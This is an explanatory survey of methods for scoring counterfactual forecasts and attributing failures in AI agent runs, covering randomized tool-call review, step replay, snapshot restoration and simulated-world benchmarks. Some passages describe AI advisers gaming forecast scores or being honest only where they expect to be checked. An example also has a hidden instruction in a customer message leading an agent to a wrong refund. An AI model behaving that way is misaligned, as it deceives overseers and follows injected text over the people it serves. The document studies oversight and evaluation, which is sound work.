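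The researchers could estimate the average effect of a review for a type of call by weighting each outcome by one over the probability of the option chosen. Since that probability is always 1/2, a success after a review counts as 2, a success without one counts as −2, and a failure counts as 0. Suppose an agent proposes 100 cancellations and the reviewer checks 50. If the agent completes the task in 40 of the checked cases and 35 of the others, the estimate is (80 − 70)/100, or a gain of 10 percentage points.

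Sawarni and colleagues improved on this by predicting each outcome from the history, then weighting only the prediction errors. Accurate predictions make the estimate more precise, and even inaccurate ones don't bias it, because the researchers know the exact probability of a review. Calls in the same run share one final outcome, so they treated each run as one independent observation when calculating uncertainty.

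Review helped GPT-5 nano both with calls that read data and with calls that change it. Among the calls that change data, the estimated gains were clearly above zero for canceling orders and changing items, but not for changing payments. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the average effect across all reading calls was close to zero, but review did help with calls that fetch account details, which a company would have missed if it had looked only at the overall average.

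A company would also want to know what would happen if it always reviewed one type of call and no others. Few of the random runs follow such a rule throughout, so estimating its effect requires a statistical model of how the benefit of review depends on the history. The researchers tested their model by running nine such rules with GPT-5 nano, 456 times each. The model and the direct runs both gave an estimated gain for all nine rules, and for eight of them the directly measured gain fell within the model's 95% confidence interval. This strongly supports the model on this benchmark, because the new runs supplied outcomes missing from the original data.

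In the second test, ToolSandbox, agents do tasks on a simulated phone and can earn partial credit. Each agent had 3,096 runs. For GPT-5 nano, reviewing calls involving time and calculations raised the score by 1.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.2 to 3.8. Within that group, reviewing calls that build a timestamp from a date and time raised it by 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6).

The timestamp result could be partly luck, because the researchers reported on 49 groups of calls without adjusting for the number of comparisons. Even if review never had any effect, about two or three of the 49 intervals would exclude zero. Sawarni and colleagues recommend confirming promising targets in a separate trial. They also note that their agents were relatively small models, and that review may help stronger agents less.

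All these estimates are averages over similar moments in many runs, so they don't show whether a review would have rescued a particular failed run. Researchers can investigate that more directly by rerunning it from that point. But the design could be used to score an AI's advice. Before each call, the AI could forecast the chance of success with and without a review, and the random choice would determine which forecast could be scored. If the Brier loss were doubled each time, the AI would do best by reporting both forecasts honestly. Sawarni and colleagues did not collect such forecasts.

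### Grave and one-off decisions

A company can decide at random whether to review a tool call because neither choice is terrible. If A and B were medical treatments and success meant survival, choosing B 10% of the time would lead to five or six more deaths per hundred patients. A government would be reckless to keep its advisers honest by accepting even a small chance of starting a war.

Lowering the probability helps only up to a point. If the principal took B once in a thousand decisions, it would take about 16,000 decisions to reach the precision in the earlier table. Chen and colleagues also point out that a promise to take a bad action may not be credible. If the adviser expects the principal to ignore the lottery whenever it picks an option that looks terrible, the adviser can again avoid being scored on A by making A look terrible.

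An adviser has an incentive to be honest even about a one-off decision, because the incentive depends only on the expected score. But a single score is weak evidence of how good the adviser is. With a 10% chance of taking B, the honest adviser's loss could be 0.03, 0.18, 0.4 or 9, depending on luck. Judging the adviser requires an average over many comparable decisions, and some decisions, such as whether a country joins a currency union, are made only once.

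One response is to randomize only when the options are nearly tied. If the chances of success are 60% and 58%, flipping a coin instead of taking the better option lowers the chance of success by one percentage point. But the principal can't safely use the adviser's forecasts to decide which options are close. Suppose the principal flips a coin when the two forecasts are within 0.1 of each other, and otherwise takes the option with the higher forecast. In the original example, the adviser could report 0 for A and 0.11 for B. The principal would take B, and the adviser's expected loss would be 0.0475 + 0.06² = 0.051, far below the 0.24 expected from honest forecasts. A safer method is for someone else to list the acceptable options before the adviser reports, and for the principal to give every option on the list some chance of being chosen.

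Competition between advisers can also remove the incentive to steer the principal toward predictable options. In *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), two or more advisers receive zero-sum scores, so one adviser's score can rise only if another's falls. With two advisers, each one's score could be the other's prediction loss minus its own on the option taken. Steering the principal toward a predictable option then makes the task easier for both and gives neither an advantage. This lets the principal randomize among only the options it would be willing to take anyway, while the advisers still have a strict incentive to be honest about those options. Forecasts about options the principal would never take remain untested.

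Wang and Pfeiffer (2023) avoid random choice by scoring forecasts against proxies instead of later outcomes, so the principal can always take the option that looks best. But a forecast that agrees with the proxy is accurate only if the proxy is accurate, and the outcome that could confirm that is still unobserved when the option isn't taken.

People can also randomize decisions where mistakes do little harm and use the results to decide how far to trust an adviser on more serious ones. This assumes that the adviser is equally honest and skilled in both settings. An AI that can tell which decisions people might randomize has a reason to be honest only about those. Even an honest AI could be good at predicting which tool calls need review and bad at predicting how a patient would do under a different treatment.

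## Rerunning a software agent from the step in question

Random review of tool calls showed how much a review helps on average, but a developer whose agent has failed wants to know which step made that run fail. In each step of a run, the language model chooses an action, such as calling a software tool, and receives the result. Because the agent is software, and its surroundings often are too, the developer can go back to any step, change it and let the agent continue, which a court cannot do with a bail decision.

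### What counts as the cause

Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, consists of failed runs by teams of AI agents and asks which step caused each failure. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, spell out its definition. Take a failed run, keep everything before step t as it was, replace the action at t with a correct one, and let the agents carry on from there. If the run now succeeds, step t is a decisive error. The cause of the failure is the earliest decisive error:

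t* = min {t : correcting step t turns failure into success}

In an example from *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Correcting either step could rescue the run, so step 5, the earlier one, meets the definition.

The definition describes an experiment, but the people who wrote the benchmark's answer key judged which step was decisive by reading the transcripts, not by running the experiment.

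### Reading the transcript

Language models did badly when they tried to find the step by reading. The best accuracy on Who&When was about 14% at first, according to Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*. Newer models do better, especially on a larger successor, *Who&When Pro* (2026). Its 12,326 failed runs come from replaying a successful run exactly up to some step and then injecting an error, so the faulty step is known. Jin and colleagues tested several methods on both benchmarks, using 1,251 text runs from the newer one:

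| Method | Who&When, automatically built teams | Who&When, handcrafted teams | Who&When Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random step | 16.4% | 5.8% | 25.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, whole transcript at once | 27.4% | 18.4% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, one step at a time | 32.0% | 19.0% | 63.6% |
| ReCast | 45.4% | 33.3% | 91.4% |

ReCast is a small network that learns to spot faulty steps from a language model's internal activations. For the results in the last column, it was trained on other runs from the same benchmark.

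The injected errors may be easy to spot from superficial cues. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple classifier that scores the words of each step separately, so it can't check one step against another. For the two agent systems in the benchmark that record their reasoning, it found the injected error in 95% to 100% of runs. In one of these systems, a text-game agent, the recorded reasoning also stops right after the error in 310 of 311 runs. Small language models trained on those runs scored at least 99.7%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps. They didn't test ReCast, so it's unknown how much of its 91.4% depends on such cues.

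A method can sometimes match the answer key without analysing the run. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found that always naming the last step matched the key for 67% to 96% of failures, depending on the set of runs. They then used replay to look for the first action that put the correct result out of reach. Only 66 of 596 failures had one. In the others, the agent gave up while it could still have finished the task, and the step where it gave up was marked in the key as the failure. For the 66 failures with a confirmed step, always naming the last step did little better than chance.

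### Redrawing one step

Shah runs an experiment instead of judging the transcript. A language model chooses its actions partly at random, so asking it again in the same situation can produce a different action. Causal Agent Replay keeps the steps before step k unchanged, has the model choose again at k, and lets the agent run to the end. It repeats this many times and compares the share of bad outcomes with the outcome of the recorded run. The software can also force a particular action, change what a tool returned, edit the history or switch to another model, but it assigns blame by having the same model choose again.

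Suppose a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. If the model makes the bad decision 60% of the time and the other steps work reliably, reruns would give these results:

| First step redrawn | Runs ending in a wrong refund | Change from the recorded run |
|---|---|---|
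| 1. Look up the order | 60% | −40 points |
| 2. Decide on the refund | 60% | −40 points |
| 3. Issue the refund | 100% | 0 |
| 4. Write the confirmation | 100% | 0 |

Although nothing was wrong with the lookup, it seems to matter as much as the decision, because redrawing step 1 also redraws step 2, and the agent now decides correctly 40% of the time. This can also mislead someone who applies the Who&When definition with a single rerun. If they replace the lookup with an equally good one, the run has a 40% chance of succeeding, and they may then conclude that the lookup caused the failure.

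Shah therefore blames the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. In the example, that step is the decision. Once the agent has made it, redrawing the later steps no longer rescues the run.

The rule's result depends on how many reruns the developer does. If the refund tool crashed once in every hundred calls, redrawing step 3 would very occasionally prevent the wrong refund. Twenty reruns would probably not show this effect, but several thousand would, and a developer following the rule would then blame step 3 instead of the decision. Developers should therefore consider the size of each effect as well as which one comes last.

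### Two mistakes that matter only together

The latest-step rule also fails when two steps together cause the failure. Shah tested this on a failed run of an invented three-step process, which fails only if the first two steps both go wrong. Each of those two steps goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn, and the third has no effect.

Redrawing from the first step lowers the chance of failure from 1 to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, an effect of 0.91. Redrawing from the second step lowers it to 0.3, an effect of 0.70. The two effects add up to 1.61, more than the 0.91 from redrawing everything. The latest-step rule would attribute the failure to the second step alone, although both steps were necessary for it.

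Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, avoid this. They require the chance of failure for each combination of steps held as they were in the failed run:

| Steps held as they were | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.09 |
| First only | 0.30 |
| Second only | 0.30 |
| Both | 1 |

Holding the first step raises the chance of failure by 0.21 if the second is free to change, and by 0.70 if the second is already held. Its Shapley value is the average of the two:

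(0.21 + 0.70)/2 = 0.455

The same calculation gives the second step the same value and the third step zero. The three values add up to 0.91. Causal Agent Replay estimated 0.44, 0.45 and about 0 from its reruns, close to the planted answer.

With 20 steps there are more than a million combinations, so the software samples random orderings of the steps instead of trying every combination. The method also sometimes keeps a later step fixed while redrawing an earlier one, which is a problem with real agents. If the new lookup finds a different order, the recorded refund may no longer make sense. Shah checked the method's accuracy only on invented processes, where this problem didn't arise.

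### Scoring a diagnosis by its repair

Canale and Soulis used replay to grade other models' explanations of failed runs. Their agents worked in the simulated back office of an online shop, where they issued refunds, adjusted stock and emailed customers. Thirteen models each read 62 failed runs and, for each run, named a step and a single replacement action. The software restored the shop to its state just before that step, executed the replacement and let the original agent finish on its own, five times. It also did five reruns with the agent's original action at the same step, as a placebo. The score is

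success rate with the replacement − success rate with the original action.

Without the placebo, a model would get credit for successes that came just from rerunning the agent. When the researchers repeated the original action at a randomly chosen step, the agent went on to succeed 27.7% of the time, even though they had selected failures that tended to recur.

In one run, an agent had paid a customer the right compensation for late deliveries, but failed because its email to the customer was missing or incomplete. The diagnoses included these:

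| Step | Replacement | Success with replacement | Success with original action | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | A different email (seven models) | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| 34 | Look up an order (two models) | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| 42 | A larger refund (one model) | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

The larger refund replaced a correct payment with a wrong one and made success impossible. When that payment was left alone, the agent wrote its email again and got it right three times out of five. A grader reading the explanations might have found all three plausible.

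The highest-scoring model, Grok 4.7, averaged 51.3 points. None of the 78 differences between pairs of models was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, so the ranking is weak evidence of which model is best. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model, possibly because they needed more than one correction. Scores for individual runs are noisier than the averages. With five reruns on each side, their standard error from chance alone can be as high as 32 points.

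A repair can succeed without identifying where the trouble began. In the earlier example, a model could get full marks for either making the agent read the policy at step 5 or correcting the refund at step 40. Either repair is enough for a developer who wants to fix that run, but someone who wants to stop future agents from skipping the policy still needs to know about step 5.

Canale and Soulis also tested whether models that can explain a failure can prevent one. Five models watched runs without knowing how they would end, and could replace one action just before the agent did something irreversible. GPT-6.1 Sol raised the success rate by 45.2 points when it diagnosed the 62 failures afterwards, but by only 30.6 points when it watched the same runs live. It tended to step in early and make the agent read something, after which the agent could still repeat its mistake. The other three models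 tested in both roles showed no significant difference between them. A model that scores well at explaining past failures may therefore not be a good supervisor.

### Snapshots that lost their place

All these results depend on restoring the earlier state correctly. Developers usually save a snapshot of the data and check it with a hash, a short code computed from the data that almost certainly changes if any of the data changes. But the hash can't detect differences in anything the snapshot left out.

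Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, measured what can go wrong. They replaced the language model with a fixed script, so that any difference between runs had to come from the environment, where each tool call failed at random 5% or 20% of the time. They saved 24 states partway through runs, restored five copies of each with identical hashes, and compared them with the run that had simply continued:

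| States, out of 24, in which | 5% tool failures | 20% tool failures |
|---|---|---|
| The five copies disagreed with one another | 0 | 0 |
| The copies differed from the live run | 9 | 20 |
| A copy differed from the live run once the random stream's position was restored too | 0 | 0 |

Computers usually get "random" numbers from a formula that produces a fixed sequence from a starting value called a seed. Suppose the sequence gives these results for tool calls: works, fails, works, works, works, works, fails. After three calls, the live run's next four results are works, works, works, fails. A copy that keeps the seed but not the position in the sequence starts over and gets works, fails, works, works. Every copy has the same error, so comparing copies with one another can't reveal it.

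The copies differed from the live run about as often as expected if they had used unrelated random numbers, which is in about 11 and 20 of the 24 states. Saving the position in the random number sequence along with the data removed every difference. So did rebuilding each state by rerunning all the earlier steps from the start, which uses up the same random numbers again.

The final grade didn't change in any of these runs, because the script retried failed calls until they worked. A developer who checked only the grade would have concluded that the snapshots were perfect. A language model might change its plan after an unexpected tool failure, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp didn't measure how often this happens.

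Besides random numbers, a snapshot can miss data that a program holds in memory. In AppWorld, another test environment, Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that copying the saved database files back had no effect, and produced no error message, until they also reset the databases in memory. They recommend that researchers always compare a restored run with an unedited reference run and report how often the two agree. None of the earlier replay methods they reviewed included these steps.

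### Same luck and fresh luck

Rerunning the agent with the random stream in its original position shows what would have happened with the same random draws. Repeating the rerun with a new stream each time shows what tends to happen from that point on, which can be very different.

Suppose a tool call fails 20% of the time. An agent makes the call once, the call fails, and the agent gives up. Would the agent have succeeded if it had tried again?

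| Luck | Chance of success without a retry | Chance of success with a retry |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh luck for both calls | 80% | 96% |
| First call fails as it did, second call unknown | 0% | 80% |
| Both calls determined by the saved stream | 0% | Either 0% or 100% |

The first row is about an intervention. A developer deciding whether to add a retry to the agent should use this row, because future runs will have new luck, and the gain is 16 points. The other rows are about the individual counterfactual, since they take into account that the first call failed in this run. A retry would probably have helped here, and the saved stream can show whether it would have. In the four-patient example, Ben's recovery on the drug was the same kind of evidence as the failed call, but nobody could look up the rest of his luck.

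Shah and Canale and Soulis both measure what tends to happen when the random draws are new. The reruns don't have to match the live run, but their random draws must be independent of one another. Five copies with the same seed, like those in the snapshot experiment, provide only one observation.

Keeping the same luck becomes harder once the changed run takes a different path. If the agent makes one extra tool call, that call uses up a random number, and every later call gets the random number meant for the one after it. A developer can limit this by giving each tool its own stream of random numbers. But a language model that reads a different message will turn the same random numbers into different words, so it isn't clear what the same luck would mean for its choices. Shah leaves this problem for later work.

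### What a developer can't rewind

Many agents run on models another company hosts, and these may not reproduce their outputs even when the request is identical. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent repeated requests to one hosted model with the same seed, and none of the four calls they could compare reproduced its output. On a server they controlled, all 34 did. Four calls are very few, but such differences have a known cause. A hosted model's arithmetic can vary slightly with the other requests the server is processing at the same time. Shah therefore reports how often replayed actions match the recorded ones. Researchers can still study what happens with fresh randomness on a hosted model by averaging many reruns, as long as the company hasn't changed the model in the meantime.

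Tools that affect the outside world cause a different problem. If the original run sent an email, repeating the run would send another without undoing the first. Shah leaves such tools out and uses imitations. A developer can also play back the real tools' responses from the original run, but after the changed step the agent may make a request that has no recorded response.

People can't be reset, so a customer who has already heard about a refund won't react as if the news were new. Researchers usually have a language model play the customer, and their results can depend on which model they choose. Naagarajan and Streif tested a program that detects failed runs from the text of the conversation. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.805 when GPT-4o played the customers and 0.547 when an open model did.

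To answer questions about what the agent read rather than what it did, researchers edit its history before it continues. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment that moved a false claim, word for word, from a model's own reasoning into a message from a user or a tool. The models then explicitly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often.

Such edits can leave the history inconsistent with the state of the world. Suppose an agent has mistakenly refunded a customer €50, and a researcher deletes the refund from the transcript but not from the shop's database. When rerun, the agent may refund the customer again. The rerun shows the effect of hiding the mistake from the agent, which can differ from the effect of never making it. To measure the effect of never making the mistake, the researcher has to restart from before the refund and change the action itself, so that the database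 and the transcript both follow from the new action.

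## Invented worlds where every branch can be run

Everything in a computer game or simulation is software, including the people, so researchers can copy the whole world, change one thing in the copy and run both versions. Both potential outcomes then occur, and researchers can score a forecast of either.

### What-if questions about simulated history

IARPA, the research agency for US intelligence, built its FOCUS program on this idea. After a failure, analysts often conclude that a different method would have prevented it, and agencies turn these conclusions into lessons. According to IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, there had been little research on how accurate such conclusions are. To find out, IARPA had hundreds of people make predictions about complex simulations.

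Quartz's *How individuals and companies can get better at making decisions* describes the first round, held before the Covid-19 pandemic. One of the simulations was Civilization V, a strategy game about building empires, with the computer playing every side. For one question, forecasters read a 57-page report on a game in which the Inca had become by far the strongest empire by turn 500. They then had to say what would have happened if the river around the Inca capital had dried up at the start. The researchers found the answer by running the game repeatedly.

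That answer is about the Inca's chances over many games, each with new luck. So the researchers scored the question as one about an intervention, although it sounds like an individual counterfactual. The report on the original game helped forecasters only insofar as it described lasting features of that world, such as who lived near whom.

The forecasters could also run 50 games of their own. Ezra Karger, then a PhD student in economics, started with those. Each game had six civilizations, so the 50 games gave 300 records of a civilization's size at turn 150, which showed how large one usually was. Karger's team discussed the river only after that. They considered that drying it up might help the Inca, because rivals might attack stronger neighbors first.

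Four teams took part. The control group were students training to be intelligence analysts. Karger's team, from the Good Judgment project, had 30 members with excellent records at forecasting real events, and scored 0.6 standard deviations above the students. Raytheon BBN recruited members of the public through advertisements in Dayton, Ohio, screened them with tests and gave them an eight-step procedure. Its recruits scored 0.37 standard deviations above the students. Charles River Analytics' *The "What If" Continuum* describes a $4.5 million project to help analysts reason about multiple paths. In the first round, however, that team did about as well as the students.

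The hardest simulation was of a pandemic. Forecasters had data for one county on a fictional island and had to say what would have happened across the whole island if schools had closed early. The Good Judgment team did best. Epidemiologists who had volunteered to advise them knew the type of model behind the simulation, but their own predictions were far off.

Known answers also let researchers compare ways of combining people's judgments. In *A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'* (Widmer, Summerville and colleagues, 2021), Raytheon's researchers and their partners had teams of three answer 18 questions each about simulations that included the games Stratego and Hanabi. Using each member's earlier forecasts as well as the final ones gave the largest improvement over a simple average, reducing the error by 0.0066. Giving more weight to people who were more accurate about what had happened increased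 the error by 0.0019. Both differences are tiny, but the second does not support choosing counterfactual forecasters by their accuracy about what happened.

DARPA, the US defense research agency, tried something similar with social science. Its Ground Truth project built four simulated societies with hidden causes for teams to investigate (Graziul, Belikov and colleagues, 2022, *Does big data serve policy?*). The project first checked that each simulation met three requirements, listed in *DARPA Ground Truth*: social scientists could apply their usual methods to it, its code matched the causal diagram used as the answer key, and its results were not trivial. A simulation could meet all three without resembling any real society.

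### Changing the government in a saved game

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) is a similar test for language models that uses Freeciv, an open-source game modeled on the Civilization series. Computer players play to turn 60, and a program summarizes the state of the game in a report. A language model reads the report and forecasts what the world will look like 30 to 210 turns later. The benchmark has 4,655 yes-or-no questions and 2,310 questions about quantities, drawn from 11 worlds. Models also answered questions about facts already in the report and made almost no mistakes, so misreading doesn't explain their errors about the future.

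To ask about interventions, Lee and colleagues copied a saved game, changed one thing and played on. They either switched a civilization's government to a republic or added 500 gold to its treasury. Each model made one forecast without knowing about the change and another after learning about it. The gain is the amount by which the second forecast came closer to what happened in the changed game:

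| Change | Smallest average gain among nine models | Largest average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Government switched to a republic | 0.029 | 0.057 |
| 500 gold added | 0.013 | 0.062 |

For comparison, the same models' average Brier scores on the ordinary yes-or-no questions ranged from 0.220 to 0.313.

All nine models gained from both changes, so they were using the information in a helpful way. But a gain doesn't show that a model got the size of the effect right. Suppose the switch raises the chance that a treasury passes some threshold from 40% to 70%, and a model that said 40% beforehand now changes its forecast:

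| Forecast after the switch | Effect implied by the forecast | Expected gain in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | +10 points | 0.05 |
| 70% | +30 points (correct) | 0.09 |
| 90% | +50 points | 0.05 |

A model that greatly underestimates the effect gains as much as one that greatly overestimates it.

Lee and colleagues also checked whether models were reacting to the change itself or just to a prompt with a condition in it. They gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a condition that changed nothing, as a placebo, and compared the errors:

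| Claude Opus 4.5's forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| With no condition | 0.169 |
| With a condition that changes nothing | 0.165 |
| With the switch to a republic | 0.360 |

The 0.360 is a Brier score, so lower is better, and the forecasts became much worse once the model learned of the switch. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. A forecaster would score 0.36 by giving a 60% chance to everything that doesn't happen and a 40% chance to everything that does.

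Lee and colleagues conclude that the content of the intervention caused the shift, and the placebo result supports that. But Opus 4.5's reaction to the intervention made its forecasts worse. It was not one of the nine models with positive gains, so the two results don't contradict each other. If the first two scores come from the unchanged game, some of the increase could also be due to the changed game being harder to predict. They present the intervention runs as demonstrations, and two changes in one game are too few to rank models by their causal understanding.

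### Why many runs make a better answer key

Chance affects what happens in a game, so playing each branch once gives a poor measure of an intervention's effect. Suppose a civilization keeps its capital in 60% of games normally and in 70% as a republic, and that luck in the two branches is independent:

| Result of one game in each branch | Probability | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the capital only as a republic | 0.7 × 0.4 = 28% | +1 |
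| Same result in both | 54% | 0 |
| Keeps the capital only without the switch | 0.3 × 0.6 = 18% | −1 |

The true effect is 0.1, which a single pair of games cannot show. In 18% of pairs, the switch would appear harmful. With 1,000 games in each branch, the difference between the two frequencies would be within about 4 percentage points of the true effect 95% of the time.

Many runs also make the scores of individual forecasts less noisy. If the true probability is q, the forecast is p, and the researchers compare p with the frequency in N runs, the expected squared error is

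(p − q)² + q(1 − q)/N.

The second term is noise. With q at 0.7, it is 0.21 for a single run and 0.0021 for 100 runs. If one forecaster says 0.7 and another says 0.6, the one who says 0.6 is worse but gets the better score on 30% of single runs. The expected difference between their scores reaches twice its standard error after about 336 such questions with one run each, or four questions with 100 runs each.

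Both approaches take roughly 340 runs in total. Repeating runs lets researchers find out who was right about one particular world, instead of only who is better on average over hundreds of worlds. That matters for training on good and bad answers, or for learning which kinds of intervention a model misunderstands. The FOCUS researchers repeated runs in this way. Lee and colleagues propose doing so for ForecastBench-Sim but have so far scored forecasts against single outcomes.

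### Programs with a hidden input

An individual counterfactual requires keeping the same luck as the original run, whereas frequencies over many games average it out. Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Counterfactuals*, posed this problem using short computer programs. Each program has an input that the model can see, x, and at least one that it can't, r. The model reads the code, the value of x and the program's output, then has to say what the output would have been with a different x and the same r.

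In one invented program of this kind, the hidden r is a whole number from 1 to 6. If x is less than 10, the program adds x and r. Otherwise, it adds them if r is less than 4 and multiplies them if r is 4 or more. It returns the remainder after dividing the result by 4.

| Hidden r | Output when x = 5 | Output when x = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 |
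| 6 | 3 | 0 |

Suppose the program ran with x = 5 and returned 2. Then r must have been 1 or 5, so with x = 12 the program would have returned 1 or 0. The correct answer includes both values, because either is consistent with the run. Vashishtha and colleagues added the remainder step to their training programs to create this kind of ambiguity. They count an answer as an exact match only if it contains all the possible outputs and no others.

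Revealing r turns this into a question about an intervention. A model given r = 5 only has to run the program with x = 12 and that value of r, which gives 0. The difference in accuracy between the two versions shows how much trouble models have inferring the hidden input from the output, the first step of the usual counterfactual calculation.

Accuracy fell by 25% to 40% on the counterfactual version for strong models of the time, such as OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. Reasoning models made almost no mistakes with code when r was revealed. On the counterfactual version, o4-mini found the exact set of answers for 90.2% of programs with long chains of if-else conditions, but for only 42.3% of those with several hidden inputs.

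Some of this difference reflects extra work, because a model that isn't given r may have to run the program for every possible r instead of once. Vashishtha and colleagues list this brute-force search as a typical way models failed, along with assuming an arbitrary value for r. Trying every r does give the correct answer, as in the table above, but on longer programs a model working by hand stops early or makes an arithmetic error. A model that could execute code would have much less trouble. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do far better.

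### What different kinds of training taught

Invented worlds can supply any number of training examples with correct answers. Vashishtha and colleagues trained small Qwen models on simple if-else programs in two ways. In supervised training, the models imitated worked solutions written by a larger model. In reinforcement learning, they wrote their own solutions and received a reward only when the final answer matched exactly. The researchers then tested them on types of program that they had not trained on. These are the exact-match scores for the model with 7 billion parameters:

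| Type of program | Before training | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple if-else (used in training) | 13.9% | 59.0% | 67.8% |
| Longer if-else | 28.2% | 41.7% | 58.3% |
| Several hidden inputs | 17.9% | 23.3% | 36.3% |
| While loops | 3.3% | 2.1% | 8.1% |

Supervised training and reinforcement learning both worked well on the familiar type of program. Supervised training helped much less on programs with several hidden inputs, and it slightly hurt performance on loops, which repeat a block of code until some condition is met. Reinforcement learning improved every score, although its 8.1% on loops is still very low. But reinforcement learning isn't always the better choice. With the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, it scored 20.2% on the familiar programs, while supervised training scored 44.4%.

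Another test of the models used word problems. Suppose an office orders 10 trays of food at $20 each, plus an undisclosed fee per tray, and pays $230. The model has to work out what 12 trays would have cost. The fee must have been $3 per tray, so the answer is $276. Reinforcement learning on code improved accuracy on these problems, but supervised training consistently failed to do so.

A possible reason is that imitation taught the models what a solution to an if-else problem looks like, while rewards taught them a procedure that works more widely. Vashishtha and colleagues had o4-mini grade the models' written reasoning. After reinforcement learning, the models usually followed the right steps even on unfamiliar programs, but made mistakes in the calculations. After supervised training, they tended to abandon those steps on harder problems.

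This is good evidence that practice in one invented setting can help in another. But the code and the word problems both include all the rules that produced the outcome, and only a number or two is missing. Someone who asks how a patient would have done on another drug doesn't have all the rules that determine the patient's outcome.

### Networks trained on random causal models

Do-PFN and CausalPFN, two systems from 2025, address the case where the rules are unknown. Both are neural networks trained on large numbers of randomly generated causal models. For each model, a program generates a table of records, then sets the treatment from outside and computes the result. The network learns to predict that result from the records. The trained network can then estimate an effect from a table of real records without further training.

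Such a network learns, in effect, to average over all the invented worlds that could have produced the records it sees. Suppose treated patients in some records recover 10 percentage points more often than untreated ones. In half of the training worlds that produce such records, the treatment adds 10 points, and in the other half it does nothing and an unrecorded confounder explains the difference. The network's best prediction of the treatment's effect is then the average, 5 points. If the designers had left out the worlds with hidden confounders, the network would predict 10 points from the same records.

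The designers' assumptions about the world therefore become part of the network, where they are harder to notice than in a written causal model. CausalPFN's training worlds contain no hidden confounders, while Do-PFN's come from a wider variety of causal structures. CausalPFN performed about as well as established methods on data from real marketing experiments, which tested which customers a campaign would influence. This is encouraging, but random assignment had already removed the confounding from those data. The result shows that the network can find differences between customers in real data, but not that it can correct for confounding when treatment isn't randomly assigned.

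### Evidence that skill carries over to the real world

All of these methods depend on the assumption that an AI good at counterfactuals in worlds with known answers will also be good at them in the real world. Lee and colleagues made the most direct comparison so far, between 30 models' accuracy on ForecastBench-Sim's yes-or-no questions and their accuracy on ForecastBench, a benchmark about real events. The rank correlation was 0.43, where 1 would mean that the two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 that the orders were unrelated. It was 0.63 for questions 30 turns ahead, fell to 0.17 at 150 turns and rose to 0.48 at 210.

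None of these forecasts involved an intervention, so the correlation can't show whether models that are good at predicting the effect of a change of government in Freeciv are also good at predicting the effects of real policies.

General capability may also explain much of the 0.43 correlation, because models that do well on most benchmarks tend to do well on both of these. Lee and colleagues report that an index of general capability has a rank correlation of 0.48 with ForecastBench-Sim and 0.68 with ForecastBench. If all three correlations came from the same models, holding general capability constant would reduce the 0.43 to about 0.16. This figure is rough because the sets of models differ slightly, but it suggests that someone who already knows a model's general capability may learn little more about its real-world forecasting from its score in the game.

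Better evidence comes from a weakness that appeared first in the game and then in real data. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) asked models for a range of possible values instead of a yes or no, and scored the whole range with a rule that amounts to adding up Brier scores over every possible threshold. More capable models did better at 30 turns but worse at 210. They detected rapid growth sooner and projected it further, so the top of their range was far too high when the growth collapsed.

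Merrill and colleagues then looked for the same pattern elsewhere. In this table, a negative number means that more capable models made worse forecasts:

| Data | Rank correlation between capability and accuracy |
|---|---|
| Freeciv, 210 turns ahead | −0.42 |
| Simulated epidemics | −0.62 |
| Simulated steady growth with similar crashes | +0.61 |
| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | −0.54 |
| US house prices, 36 months ahead | −0.67 |
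| Prices during hyperinflation | −0.59 |
| US measles cases before the vaccine, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 |
| Recent US influenza | +0.14 |

The researchers specified in advance that the cause was accelerating growth that might suddenly end. Measles fits that description, but influenza grows less explosively, and its correlation was indistinguishable from zero. The researchers chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation data because the trend broke, which could have exaggerated the pattern, but they used every suitable measles season from 1928 to 1962. The invented world revealed a real weakness because it shared this kind of growth with real data.

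Even this weakness depended on what information the models were given. For the COVID-19 data, the correlation was −0.49 when they received only unlabeled numbers and +0.39 when the researchers also named the country and start date. Naming the subject made no difference for hyperinflation. When one model forecast Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, its response included the possibility that a currency reform would stabilize them, but it still followed the trend and gave a median about seven million times too high.

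The scoring rule also matters. On yes-or-no questions about the same Freeciv worlds, more capable models did better at the longest horizon, with a correlation of 0.45. A developer using the game to choose a model would therefore prefer different models depending on the type of question.

### Reasons to doubt it

The evidence from FOCUS is mixed on whether expertise in real events carries over to simulated ones. The Good Judgment team's forecasting skill did carry over, and they won three of the five Civilization V rounds and every round of the other simulations. But they were also an experienced team with a careful procedure, which may explain their success as much as individual skill does. The epidemiologists' knowledge of real pandemics didn't carry over to a simulated one. Don Moore, a psychologist who studies overconfidence, told Quartz that curing it in one area doesn't guarantee curing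 it in another.

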